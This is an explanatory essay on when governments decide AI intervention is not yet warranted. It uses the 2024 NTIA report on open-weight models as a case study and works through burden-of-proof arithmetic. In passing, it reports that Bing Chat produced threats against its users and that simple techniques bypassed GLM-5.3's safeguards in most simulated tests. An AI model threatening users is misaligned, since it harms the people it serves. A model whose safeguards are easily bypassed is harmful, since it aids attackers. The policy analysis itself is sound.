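# Deciding that no AI intervention is warranted yet: standards of evidence for waiting and for ending the wait

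## What it means to decide that no action is warranted yet

A not-yet decision is a reasoned, public conclusion that an intervention is not justified now but might be later. An intervention is any official measure aimed at a risk, from a duty to report accidents to a ban. Governments have long made such decisions about chemicals, medicines and financial products, and they now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024, for example, the United States government published a report on AI models that anyone can download, and recommended watching them for the time being rather than restricting them. Such a decision can look like neglect, because neither produces a new rule. Unlike neglect, it requires officials to examine the question, reach a conclusion and give reasons that anyone can check afterwards.

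The AI in question is mostly general-purpose, meaning that one model can write text, produce computer code and carry out many other tasks, where older systems did one. Frontier models are the most capable of these at a given time. Developers make a model by training it on very large amounts of data, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can alter or withdraw the model after release. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can undo its release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research with advisers from more than 30 countries, adds that users can remove such a model's safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. Officials learn what a model can do largely from capability evaluations, which test whether it can do something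 dangerous, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. Developers or government specialists often run these tests before release.

### Four kinds of inaction

In *Inaction and public policy*, the political scientists McConnell and ’t Hart (2019) define policy inaction as an instance or pattern of not intervening on an issue within a body's actual or potential remit when plausible interventions were available. The last condition keeps the concept manageable. The definition covers a government that lets inflation erode its welfare budget when it could realistically have acted, but not one that fails to abolish all social services overnight.

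That definition covers quite different cases. The simplest is never looking, which McConnell and ’t Hart call inadvertent inaction and trace to limited attention and institutional blind spots. One of their examples is Amy Zegart's finding that, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA could not recognise the threat from Al Qaeda because it was still stuck in a Cold War mindset. Nobody in such a case has made a decision, so there are no reasons to examine.

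Postponement means that officials know about a question and put off answering it. The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2014) observe in *The Law of "Not Now"* that American agencies often do this, partly because limited resources force them to set priorities. An agency that has postponed a question has made no finding about whether the evidence is weak or strong.

A not-yet decision goes further than a postponement because the body has considered the question and decided that present evidence doesn't warrant action. McConnell and ’t Hart would class many postponements and not-yet decisions alike as calculated inaction, because they sort cases by motive and the motive can be the same. The difference matters to anyone judging the decision afterwards. Critics can accuse officials who postponed of having the wrong priorities, whereas officials who reached a not-yet decision have made a claim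 about the evidence that can turn out to be false.

A body can also find that intervention will never be warranted. Jan-Rudolph Thorbecke, a nineteenth-century Dutch prime minister, held that government had no role in shaping the arts, and no new facts about the arts would have changed that view. Other findings of "never" rest on a judgement that the risk does not exist, and these can be hard to distinguish from "not yet". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre on geopolitics and technology, who dismissed policy on AI discrimination as "a solution in search of a problem" and then said there had been no massive evidence of such discrimination. Dismissing the problem closes the question, but citing a lack of evidence allows anyone who finds some to reopen it.

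Two more of McConnell and ’t Hart's types of inaction can be passed off as a decision that action is not yet warranted. In imposed inaction, a powerful opponent blocks the measure, and in reluctant inaction, the government lacks the money or the tools. Officials in either position may well think the measure is warranted, but it is more comfortable to announce that the evidence is not there yet than to admit, for example, that they lost the vote. McConnell and ’t Hart caution that the label for a given case is often open to dispute. One reasonable sign of a genuine not-yet decision is that the deciding body names the measure it has declined and the evidence it found insufficient.

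### The ladder of interventions

A body rarely waits on everything at once. McConnell and ’t Hart describe a government that reforms unemployment benefits and creates retraining programmes but declines to subsidise employers or create jobs, so there is no single answer to whether it has "acted on unemployment". The same is true of AI policy. The options can be arranged as a ladder, with higher rungs generally restricting developers more. In the ladder below, the lower rungs come from Casper and colleagues' list of fifteen evidence-seeking measures.

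| Rung | What it demands of a developer | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Tell the government that a frontier model exists | Process |
| Documentation | Record intended uses, risk assessments and security arrangements | Process |
| Incident reporting | Report substantial accidents and misuse promptly | Process |
| Compulsory testing | Let outside specialists assess the model | Process |
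| Conditions on release | Put specified safeguards in place first | Substantive |
| Restricted release | Offer the model only to approved users, or keep the weights private | Substantive |
| Ban | Do not build or release the model | Substantive |

A process measure produces information, through reporting, testing or audits, without restricting what developers may build or release. A substantive measure restricts what developers may build or release, or what anyone may use. Casper and colleagues give an example from the food industry, where a duty to print nutrition facts is process regulation and a ban on an ingredient is substantive. They define the terms slightly differently, saying that substantive rules limit what developers do with their systems and process rules limit how they do it. Under their definition, a duty to fit safeguards before release might count as process regulation, but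 it belongs on the substantive side because it stops developers from releasing a model without safeguards. Compulsory testing is also close to the line, and it becomes part of a restriction once a regulator can block a release because of a test result.

Casper and colleagues argue that thin scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. For process rules, they consider it a reason to go ahead, because such rules generate the evidence that everyone agrees is missing. One of their examples is Bing Chat, a web assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023 and that sometimes produced threats against its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a public report on them, so outside researchers could not learn which technical and institutional choices had led to the behaviour. A government that waits for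 such evidence without requiring reports may wait a long time.

The obvious objection to process rules is their cost. Casper and colleagues reply that these rules are generally much less burdensome than substantive ones, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome of them, such as risk assessments. That is a fair answer for those three companies, but a weaker one for a small developer with no compliance staff. Another worry is that the information companies must report may lead to restrictions later. The reply is that the information would then have persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This seems right, at least where the information is accurate. It is still unclear how much useful information the rules produce, and Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that it was too early to assess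 in detail how the first legal requirements would affect companies' practices or the risks themselves.

A government can wait on one kind of intervention while acting on another, as California did. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, arguing in part that it addressed future risks nobody had yet observed. The following year, the state adopted SB 53, which requires developers to be transparent about their safety frameworks and requires incidents to be reported. Jurisdictions also differ a good deal in how much they have intervened. When Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against their fifteen measures in February 2025, the European Union had nine in full and five in part. The United Kingdom had one, its government institute for testing AI.

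### Who decides, and who can only advise

Legislatures can enact any measure on the ladder. Their committees can often stop a measure by not advancing it, and Canada's proposed AI and Data Act got no further than a House of Commons committee. Ministries draft bills and set policy. Regulators act within the powers that a legislature has given them, so a regulator without the relevant power cannot really decide to wait, because it has no action to withhold. The European Commission has enforcement powers under the EU's AI Act, and those powers start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing on the expert review.

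Expert panels have no power to decide whether to intervene. Bengio and colleagues stay out of that decision more than most, since they synthesise the science and make no policy recommendations. A minister who cites such a review as grounds for waiting adds a judgement that the scientists did not make.

AI testing institutes produce much of the evidence used to decide whether to wait, but they make few of those decisions. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has more than 100 technical specialists who test advanced systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Narayan (2026). But it cannot compel a company to hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A company that expects an unfavourable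 result could decline the test, leaving ministers with less evidence for deciding whether to wait.

In October 2026 Narayan told the British Parliament that the state could not rely solely on companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. Narayan also announced stronger government cyber defences and a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Neither step restricts what a developer may release. Around the same time the government tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If it passes, testing in Britain could become mandatory instead of voluntary, and the country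 would be adopting an intermediate intervention while still waiting on the strongest ones.

In the United States, courts review some of these decisions, though the law on the subject is unsettled. Federal agencies must act "within a reasonable time" even if Congress has set no deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*. The Supreme Court went further in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 case about greenhouse gases from new vehicles. On Sunstein and Vermeule's reading, described in The Regulatory Review's *How Should We Judge Agencies' Decisions "Not to Decide?"*, the Court seemed to hold that an agency deciding whether to decide may consider only the factors relevant to the decision itself. Taken literally, that would forbid agencies to defer a question because of staff shortages or awkward politics, as they commonly do. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, by contrast, the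 Court treated an agency's choice not to bring an enforcement action as presumptively beyond review. On the stricter reading of *Massachusetts v. EPA*, an agency that waits because it has examined the evidence and found it insufficient has a stronger legal position than one that waits because it has been busy.

### Two errors and the evidence dilemma

A body that has to choose between acting and waiting can make one of two errors. A false alarm is acting on a risk that was not real, and a missed danger is waiting when the risk was real. Neither error is automatically worse. McConnell and ’t Hart see no reason in principle to value action over inaction, and they note that advisers often warn governments against knee-jerk responses to a crisis.

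Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed dangers, and vice versa. Suppose a ministry receives warnings about 100 possible risks, of which 20 are real, though nobody can yet tell which. If it acts on weak evidence, it might catch 18 of the real risks but also act on 30 that turn out to be nothing. If it waits for strong evidence, the false alarms might fall to 5, while the missed dangers rise from 2 to 10. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake because it separates real risks from the rest more clearly, which is why process measures appeal to a body otherwise inclined to wait.

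Policymakers have to make decisions about a new technology before there is strong scientific evidence of its benefits or risks, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may create, and possibly entrench, ineffective or unnecessary regulation, but serious harm may occur without adequate safeguards in place if policymakers wait for conclusive data. Early action can fail even when a government is right about the risk, because it may choose a measure that does not work. For instance, some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which these thresholds do not count.

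Many technologies arrive before there is evidence about them, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why AI is a hard case. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Developers keep to themselves much of what they know about the data they used and the safety problems that came up during development. The researchers also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use.

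Inconclusive evidence does not by itself settle whether to act. In 2025 several AI companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the danger was real, but the companies treated the possibility as reason enough to add safeguards when they released the models. A government could treat the same test results as grounds for waiting if its rules place the burden of proof on those who want a measure.

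## A worked case: the 2024 United States report on open model weights

The American report on open-weight models is a useful case because the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) wrote down what it declined to do, why, and what the government should do in the meantime. NTIA is the part of the Commerce Department that advises the President on communications policy. President Biden requested the report in an October 2023 executive order on AI. The agency invited public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published the report that July.

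The order limited the question to "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that are good at seriously dangerous tasks, or would be after easy changes. Such tasks include helping non-experts make weapons and automating cyberattacks.

### The finding and the three options

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA could not conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. Developers could go on releasing weights while neither was proven, so in practice the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted a restriction.

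NTIA weighed three policies. One was to restrict the weights, for instance through a ban on wide distribution, export controls, licences, or a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks. Restrictions would make it harder for malicious users to adapt a model. They would also slow safety research that depends on access to weights, and might push investment and talent to more permissive countries. If other countries with capable developers did not follow, the risks would persist whatever the United States did.

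At the other extreme, the government could accept openness or actively promote it with subsidies and procurement rules. That would burden developers least, but NTIA thought it would leave officials less able to understand the risks or prepare for them.

The agency chose a middle course of monitoring the models and building the capacity to respond. It acknowledged that monitoring costs public money, that reporting duties burden small companies most, and that a badly run programme could use up its budget without reducing the risk much. In terms of the ladder of interventions, NTIA declined a substantive measure and recommended process measures, including compulsory audits where appropriate.

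### What counts as marginal risk

Most of the report's reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. NTIA counted a risk only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller AI models. Future open models also had to add risk beyond that of models already released, since a restriction can do little about weights people have already downloaded.

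The agency stated that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with biological or chemical weapons than information already on the internet. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, since attackers could already find free hacking tools online and might not think AI models worth the effort of adopting. It suggested that the most significant near-term risk might be more convincing phishing messages.

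The test sensibly avoids blaming AI for dangers already posed by information in a library. But comparing each new open model with those already released can miss a gradual increase in risk. If each model is slightly more capable than the last, no single release adds much risk, even though ten together may add a great deal. NTIA partly recognized this problem, warning that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another one. Comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, would capture the accumulated risk.

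### The argument that a ban would cut off evidence

NTIA also argued that prohibiting the release of weights would limit the evidence needed to decide whether a prohibition was justified. Laboratory tests cannot reveal all the ways people will use a released model, and they cannot easily show whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Outside researchers with access to the weights can study such questions.

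A government that relied on this argument alone could wait forever, because the argument would apply just as well to each new generation of models. Another problem, which the agency acknowledged, is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the dangerous model, when a restriction could no longer do much good.

NTIA's solution was to monitor closed models as a leading indicator, a measurement that warns of a risk before it arrives. Developers of closed models usually reach a new capability first, and the agency expected open-weight models to show similar abilities "within months or years". It called this delay the "policymaking runway". Waiting is justified only if the delay is long enough for policymakers to act.

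### Collect, evaluate, act

The plan for the waiting period had three steps. The first was to collect evidence through audits, government and outside research, and a portfolio of specific risks, both likely and unlikely. NTIA wanted each risk to have at least one indicator, a threshold for that indicator, and a set of possible responses.

In the second step, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds, measure the runway, and revise their definitions as the technology changed. NTIA illustrated the need for revision with Meta's Llama 3 8B. At 8 billion parameters, the model was too small to fall under the executive order's definition, but it beat Llama 2 70B, an older model that the definition covered, on a number of tests.

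The third step was to act, though the wording was cautious. Once a risk crossed its threshold, meaning that marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits, the government should "consider" intervening. Restrictions on weights would require "significant evidence of risk". Officials should also ask whether they could reduce the danger more effectively by other means, such as controlling the physical materials for a weapon or improving the filters that catch phishing emails.

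NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or deal with them effectively, so a large part of its advice was to hire people and build that capacity. This admission is central to the plan because NTIA was recommending that the government wait under supervision when much of that supervision did not yet exist.

### The appendix matrix

An appendix gives an example of how indicators might lead to a response when an AI model enables more people to make a weapon. A table combines two indicators, the least expertise a person would need with the model's help and how easily that person could get the materials. Its cells list the responses an agency might consider. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models of a specific class, "materials" means restricting the physical ingredients, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on further training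 of closed models with sensitive data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Materials |
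| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Any of the three | Any of the three | Models or materials | Do nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

NTIA worked through one cell, in which someone with a specialised master's degree could use a model to make the weapon with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions. NTIA said the government should then consider restricting either the models or the materials.

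Only three of the grid's sixteen cells list doing nothing as the response. Restricting models never appears in the doctorate column, presumably because few people hold such degrees and those who do need less help. In the bottom row, where the law already controls the materials tightly, the response changes from doing nothing to restricting models as soon as a hobbyist can do what previously took a master's degree. A risk can also move to a different row without any progress in AI, for example if a government relaxes its checks on buyers.

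The grid does not specify how sure an evaluator has to be. The evaluator must decide that a hobbyist can or cannot make the weapon, and no column covers the conclusion several companies reached in 2025, that they could not rule it out. Two agencies with the same test results could therefore choose different columns, and one might restrict a model that the other left alone.

It would be unfair to press this point too hard, because NTIA offered the grid only as a template to show how a decision might work. Even within the example, officials "may or may not" recommend the response in a cell. NTIA set no threshold in the report that would oblige anyone to act, and it left real thresholds to specialists in each field.

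### What the government did next

No federal agency appears to have published the portfolio of indicators and thresholds that NTIA recommended. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, within six months of the report, and his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged the release of open-weight models that July. These changes moved federal policy from the middle option NTIA had chosen towards the one it had rejected as too passive.

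A closed model then provided the kind of warning NTIA had hoped for. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, reports that the company gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Concern about Mythos prompted an executive order in June, under which companies can let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), a news report, called the scheme an about-face for an administration that had been hands-off.

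The new scheme left out the models that NTIA had been asked about. In August the White House told companies that the voluntary reviews would exempt open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Citing people familiar with the plan, China's state news agency, Xinhua, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models might face review later if they made a breakthrough in capability, and that the White House did not intend to publish the framework. The breakthrough condition is a kind of trigger, but outsiders cannot check whether a model has met it if the framework is unpublished.

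The government did test Chinese open models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed federal AI safety institute. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and published an assessment of GLM-5.3, made by Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), on 17 September 2026. Fasano and colleagues quote its conclusion that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so the comparison with its own better-protected models deserves some caution. But the security firm Irregular also found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open model it had tested. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

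Officials spent the second half of 2026 debating what to do about such models. In July they discussed procurement limits and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026) reports that they were still considering a ban in late August. By November the administration was weighing whether to make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Disclosure is formally a process measure, but the officials behind this proposal hoped it would discourage companies from using the models at all.

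The sharpest official criticism of waiting came on 20 November 2026, in a joint report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared Chinese AI models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. "The warning came early. The response came far too late," the chairmen wrote. They think AI will be harder to remove because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into other products.

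The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). This would restrict use, and is narrower than the ban on release that NTIA considered. Congress can control which models run in American power stations even though it cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing its weights.

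### How long the runway is now

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag using a single index of general ability. For each major open model, the lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

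The 93 days include the 29 that had passed since Moonshot released the weights, because an open model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. NTIA's runway ends when the open model is released, so by its definition the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is 64 days. The actual runway may be longer, since Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government with access to those models would get its warning sooner.

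The runway NTIA described was already short when its report came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released the same month, was 71 days behind on Raschka's measure. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95. These figures show no steady trend, which counts against the idea that a comfortable lead has recently collapsed.

General ability is a poor guide to any particular danger, however. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, reported a longer gap in cybersecurity, with GLM-5.3 scoring where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. But the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee wrote that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held, "particularly" in cybersecurity. They relied on a different comparison, in which GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about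 as well as Mythos Preview had five months before. An average over many tests and a comparison on one dangerous skill can easily differ by a month or two.

The difference between five months and seven hardly matters for policy. NTIA's report took nine months from the executive order to publication, and the House investigation took seven. An American agency that began a similar inquiry on the day a closed model gained a dangerous ability would probably finish after an open model had matched it. The lag between closed and open models is useful only if officials have already chosen their response when the closed model gains the ability.

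### Whether the wait was right

One argument for NTIA's decision is that a restriction would certainly have burdened researchers and small companies, while its benefit was speculative. NTIA had found no sign that any model helped people make biological or chemical weapons beyond what the internet offered, and its evidence on cyberattacks was unclear.

Later events also support the agency's point about foreign developers. The open models that worried Washington most in 2026 were Chinese, and an American rule in 2024 would not have covered them. The House Homeland Security Committee says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American frontier models and copy their abilities. Keeping Meta's weights private would not have prevented this copying.

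The worst has not happened either. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures then followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs. One reason he gave was that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. For example, a hacker who has a way to break into a web browser still has to lure people to a malicious site.

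Some evidence points the other way. In 2024 NTIA could suppose that attackers would not bother with open models. Epoch AI has since shown that GLM-5.3 can cheaply turn published security fixes into working attacks before users receive the update (Lee, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The House chairmen also point to South Korea, where several large banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This again raises the question of marginal risk, since it is hard to say how much the model added to what a skilled attacker could have done without it.

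The stronger complaint is that the government met only some of the conditions NTIA attached to waiting. NTIA advised it to hold off on restrictions and meanwhile to set thresholds, monitor the runway and build the means to respond. The government held off and did some of the monitoring through CAISI's tests, but CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 after its release, too late to restrict its weights. Mythos provided about five months' warning, which Anthropic and its partners used to repair software. Federal officials used part of that time to design a review that exempted open models. They could not have stopped Zhipu, but with a plan made in advance, they could have known which systems to protect first and which uses of the model to restrict.

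The decision not to restrict weights looks right on the evidence of July 2024, but the failure to carry out the rest of the plan looks like a mistake, and it makes the decision harder to revisit. When GLM-5.3 drew attention from Lambert and the House chairmen in the same autumn, Lambert expected people to cope, if imperfectly, with the difficulty it posed, while the chairmen saw a danger that Washington was again slow to address. If an agency had written down in 2024 what an open model would have to do in cybersecurity to justify restrictions, they could at least have argued about whether GLM-5.3 had done it.

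## Who must prove what, and to what standard

Even with a written threshold, Lambert and the House chairmen could have disagreed about who had to show that GLM-5.3 had crossed it, and how convincingly. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for the side with the burden to win. An American drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so a lack of evidence keeps the medicine off the market. AI companies generally have no such duty when they release a model, so it stays available even if evidence of its safety is lacking.

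Courts settle who must prove what, and to what standard, before a trial starts. Bodies that decide an AI intervention isn't warranted yet often don't state either rule, so readers have to infer both from the outcome.

### One set of facts, three standards

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to require extra safeguards on a new model. Its specialists recruit 40 people with no training in biology and give them a laboratory task that stands in for one step in making a dangerous pathogen. Twenty can use the model and the internet, and the other twenty have only the internet. Seven people with the model finish the task, compared with three without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in seven.

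Given everything they know, the specialists think it 85% likely that the model helps with the task. If it does, they see a 50% chance that this help would carry over to making a pathogen. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 43% that the model would help a novice make a pathogen, which is the claim the ministry cares about.

The ministry can act if it needs only "reasonable grounds for concern". The phrase has no fixed number, but if it means a one-in-ten chance, 43% is enough. If the ministry must show that the claim is "more likely than not", it has to wait. It could act on the 85% if the law asked only whether the model helped with the task, so the decision depends on exactly what the law requires someone to prove. The ministry cannot meet a standard of "conclusive proof", say 95%, even by repeating the trial with more people, because most of the doubt is about whether the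 task resembles the real work.

Now suppose the developer has to show that the model would not help, which the specialists think 57% likely.

| Standard of proof | Ministry must show that the model helps (43%) | Developer must show that it does not (57%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds (10%) | Safeguards required | No safeguards required |
| More likely than not (over 50%) | No safeguards required | No safeguards required |
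| Conclusive proof (95%) | No safeguards required | Safeguards required |

If the standard is "more likely than not", moving the burden changes nothing here. It would matter only if both sides were equally likely to be right, or if the specialists felt unable to give a figure. If the standard is 95%, whichever side has the burden loses at every probability between 5% and 95%, a range that probably includes most open questions about AI. If the standard is very low, the side with the burden wins whenever there are reasonable grounds for both views.

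NTIA had left the burden of proof with anyone who wanted a restriction. In 2025, the companies that could not rule out that their models could help someone make biological weapons in effect took that burden on themselves.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Five days before Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy". They reason that AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks and of how to reduce them, that this understanding is still quite limited, and that significant legislation passed without it may do more harm than good. They do not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be.

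Hardly anyone disputes that policy should rest on science, but people disagree about what counts as evidence. Health officials mostly mean clinical trials and observational data, while economic policymakers also accept forecasts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts predictions, modelling and historical comparisons as well as harm that has already occurred. For catastrophic risks, what counts as evidence can matter more than how much is required. Transformer, an AI policy publication, pointed out in 2024 that ideally nobody will ever have real-world evidence of an AI catastrophe. If only observed harm counts, a government cannot act in time, however little evidence it requires. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before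 the 1986 disaster.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, including theory and simulations as well as tests. But developers' private tests are often the best information about a new model, and outsiders usually cannot replicate them. A ministry that insisted on rigorous evidence might therefore have to set aside the most relevant results it had.

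Scientific consensus would be an even harder standard to meet. Bommasani knew of no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, create one. The United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI around the time the article appeared, but the panel's exact function was then unclear.

Casper and colleagues agree that understanding is limited, but they think the available evidence is skewed in ways that time alone will not correct. Companies choose what to disclose and sometimes what to write down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help an opposing lawyer. If employees follow such advice, a regulator who later examines the company's files will find little evidence in them.

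Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot a language model making openly hostile remarks about a demographic group, and developers can train it to stop, but the model may still associate the group with unflattering ideas, which is harder to detect. Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, can also mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability.

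Industry funding is another factor. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top twenty organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which a large majority of the computer science academics examined had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies.

This is good reason to think the evidence is biased, but it doesn't show how much a regulator should correct for the bias, or that every bias points the same way. Developers have commercial reasons to hide failures, yet some also publish alarming results about what their models can do. AI safety researchers have some incentive to find dangers. It seems safer to conclude only that silence from a company with no duty to report is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

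The two groups disagree most concretely about the harm that ill-informed rules can do. Bommasani and colleagues objected, for example, that no solid evidence supported the computing-power thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order, and called for more rigorous studies to set the criteria. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power can be a poor proxy for danger, but they would still use it to decide which models must be registered. If the threshold is wrong, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, a risk Casper and colleagues call practically negligible. They are more persuasive about registration. The demand for better evidence is much stronger for a rule that could keep a model off the market, because a badly chosen threshold would do real damage there.

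Casper and colleagues' central worry, which Bing Chat illustrated, is that a government that demands evidence before requiring reports may never get that evidence. Bommasani and colleagues largely avoid this problem, since they wrote that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and they wanted an early-warning system that included reports of harm. The criticism applies better to Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues quote. Casado would depart from the existing regulatory regime only "once we understand the marginal risks". Taken literally, that would postpone even a rule intended to measure those risks.

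Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of the motives behind some calls for evidence. They compare recent calls to a cancer doctor's appeal to Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They point out that five of the seventeen academics behind the 2024 statement, including a vice-president at Meta, had industry affiliations that it did not list. A general note about unlisted affiliations appeared the following month.

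Such ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong. Transformer suggested a more useful check, which is whether people who call for evidence will say in advance which findings should trigger a rule.

By July 2025 much of the original group had moved closer to its critics' position. With several new co-authors, they recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and acknowledged that others had sometimes used evidence-based policy to justify inaction. The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive measures.

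### Should the standard rise with the measure?

A natural compromise is to require stronger proof for more burdensome and more permanent measures. A duty to file a report would then need only reasonable grounds for concern, while a ban would need much stronger evidence.

The arithmetic behind this is simple. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a missed danger, meaning the harm that the measure would have prevented. Acting is better on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

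*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the standard of proof. A reporting duty might cost $1 million if the danger is not real and prevent $19 million of harm if it is. The standard is then 1/20, or 5%. The ministry's 43% exceeds that, so it should impose the duty. Keeping the model off the market might cost $600 million if the danger is not real and prevent $400 million of harm if it is. The standard is then 60%, which is above 43%, so the ministry should not keep the model off the market.

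But the formula also includes *M*, which the compromise as usually stated leaves out. If withholding the model would prevent $2.4 billion of harm, the standard falls to 20%, and the ministry should withhold it on the same evidence. Governments tend to consider their most expensive measures when the possible harm is greatest, so the higher cost raises the standard while the greater harm lowers it. The cost of a ban alone is therefore not enough reason to require strong proof.

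A restriction that expires after a year does less harm than a permanent one if it turns out to be a mistake, so a lower standard of proof is reasonable. But releasing open weights is also permanent. Officials who consider permanence only when judging their own measures could allow an irreversible release while refusing a temporary restriction for lack of proof.

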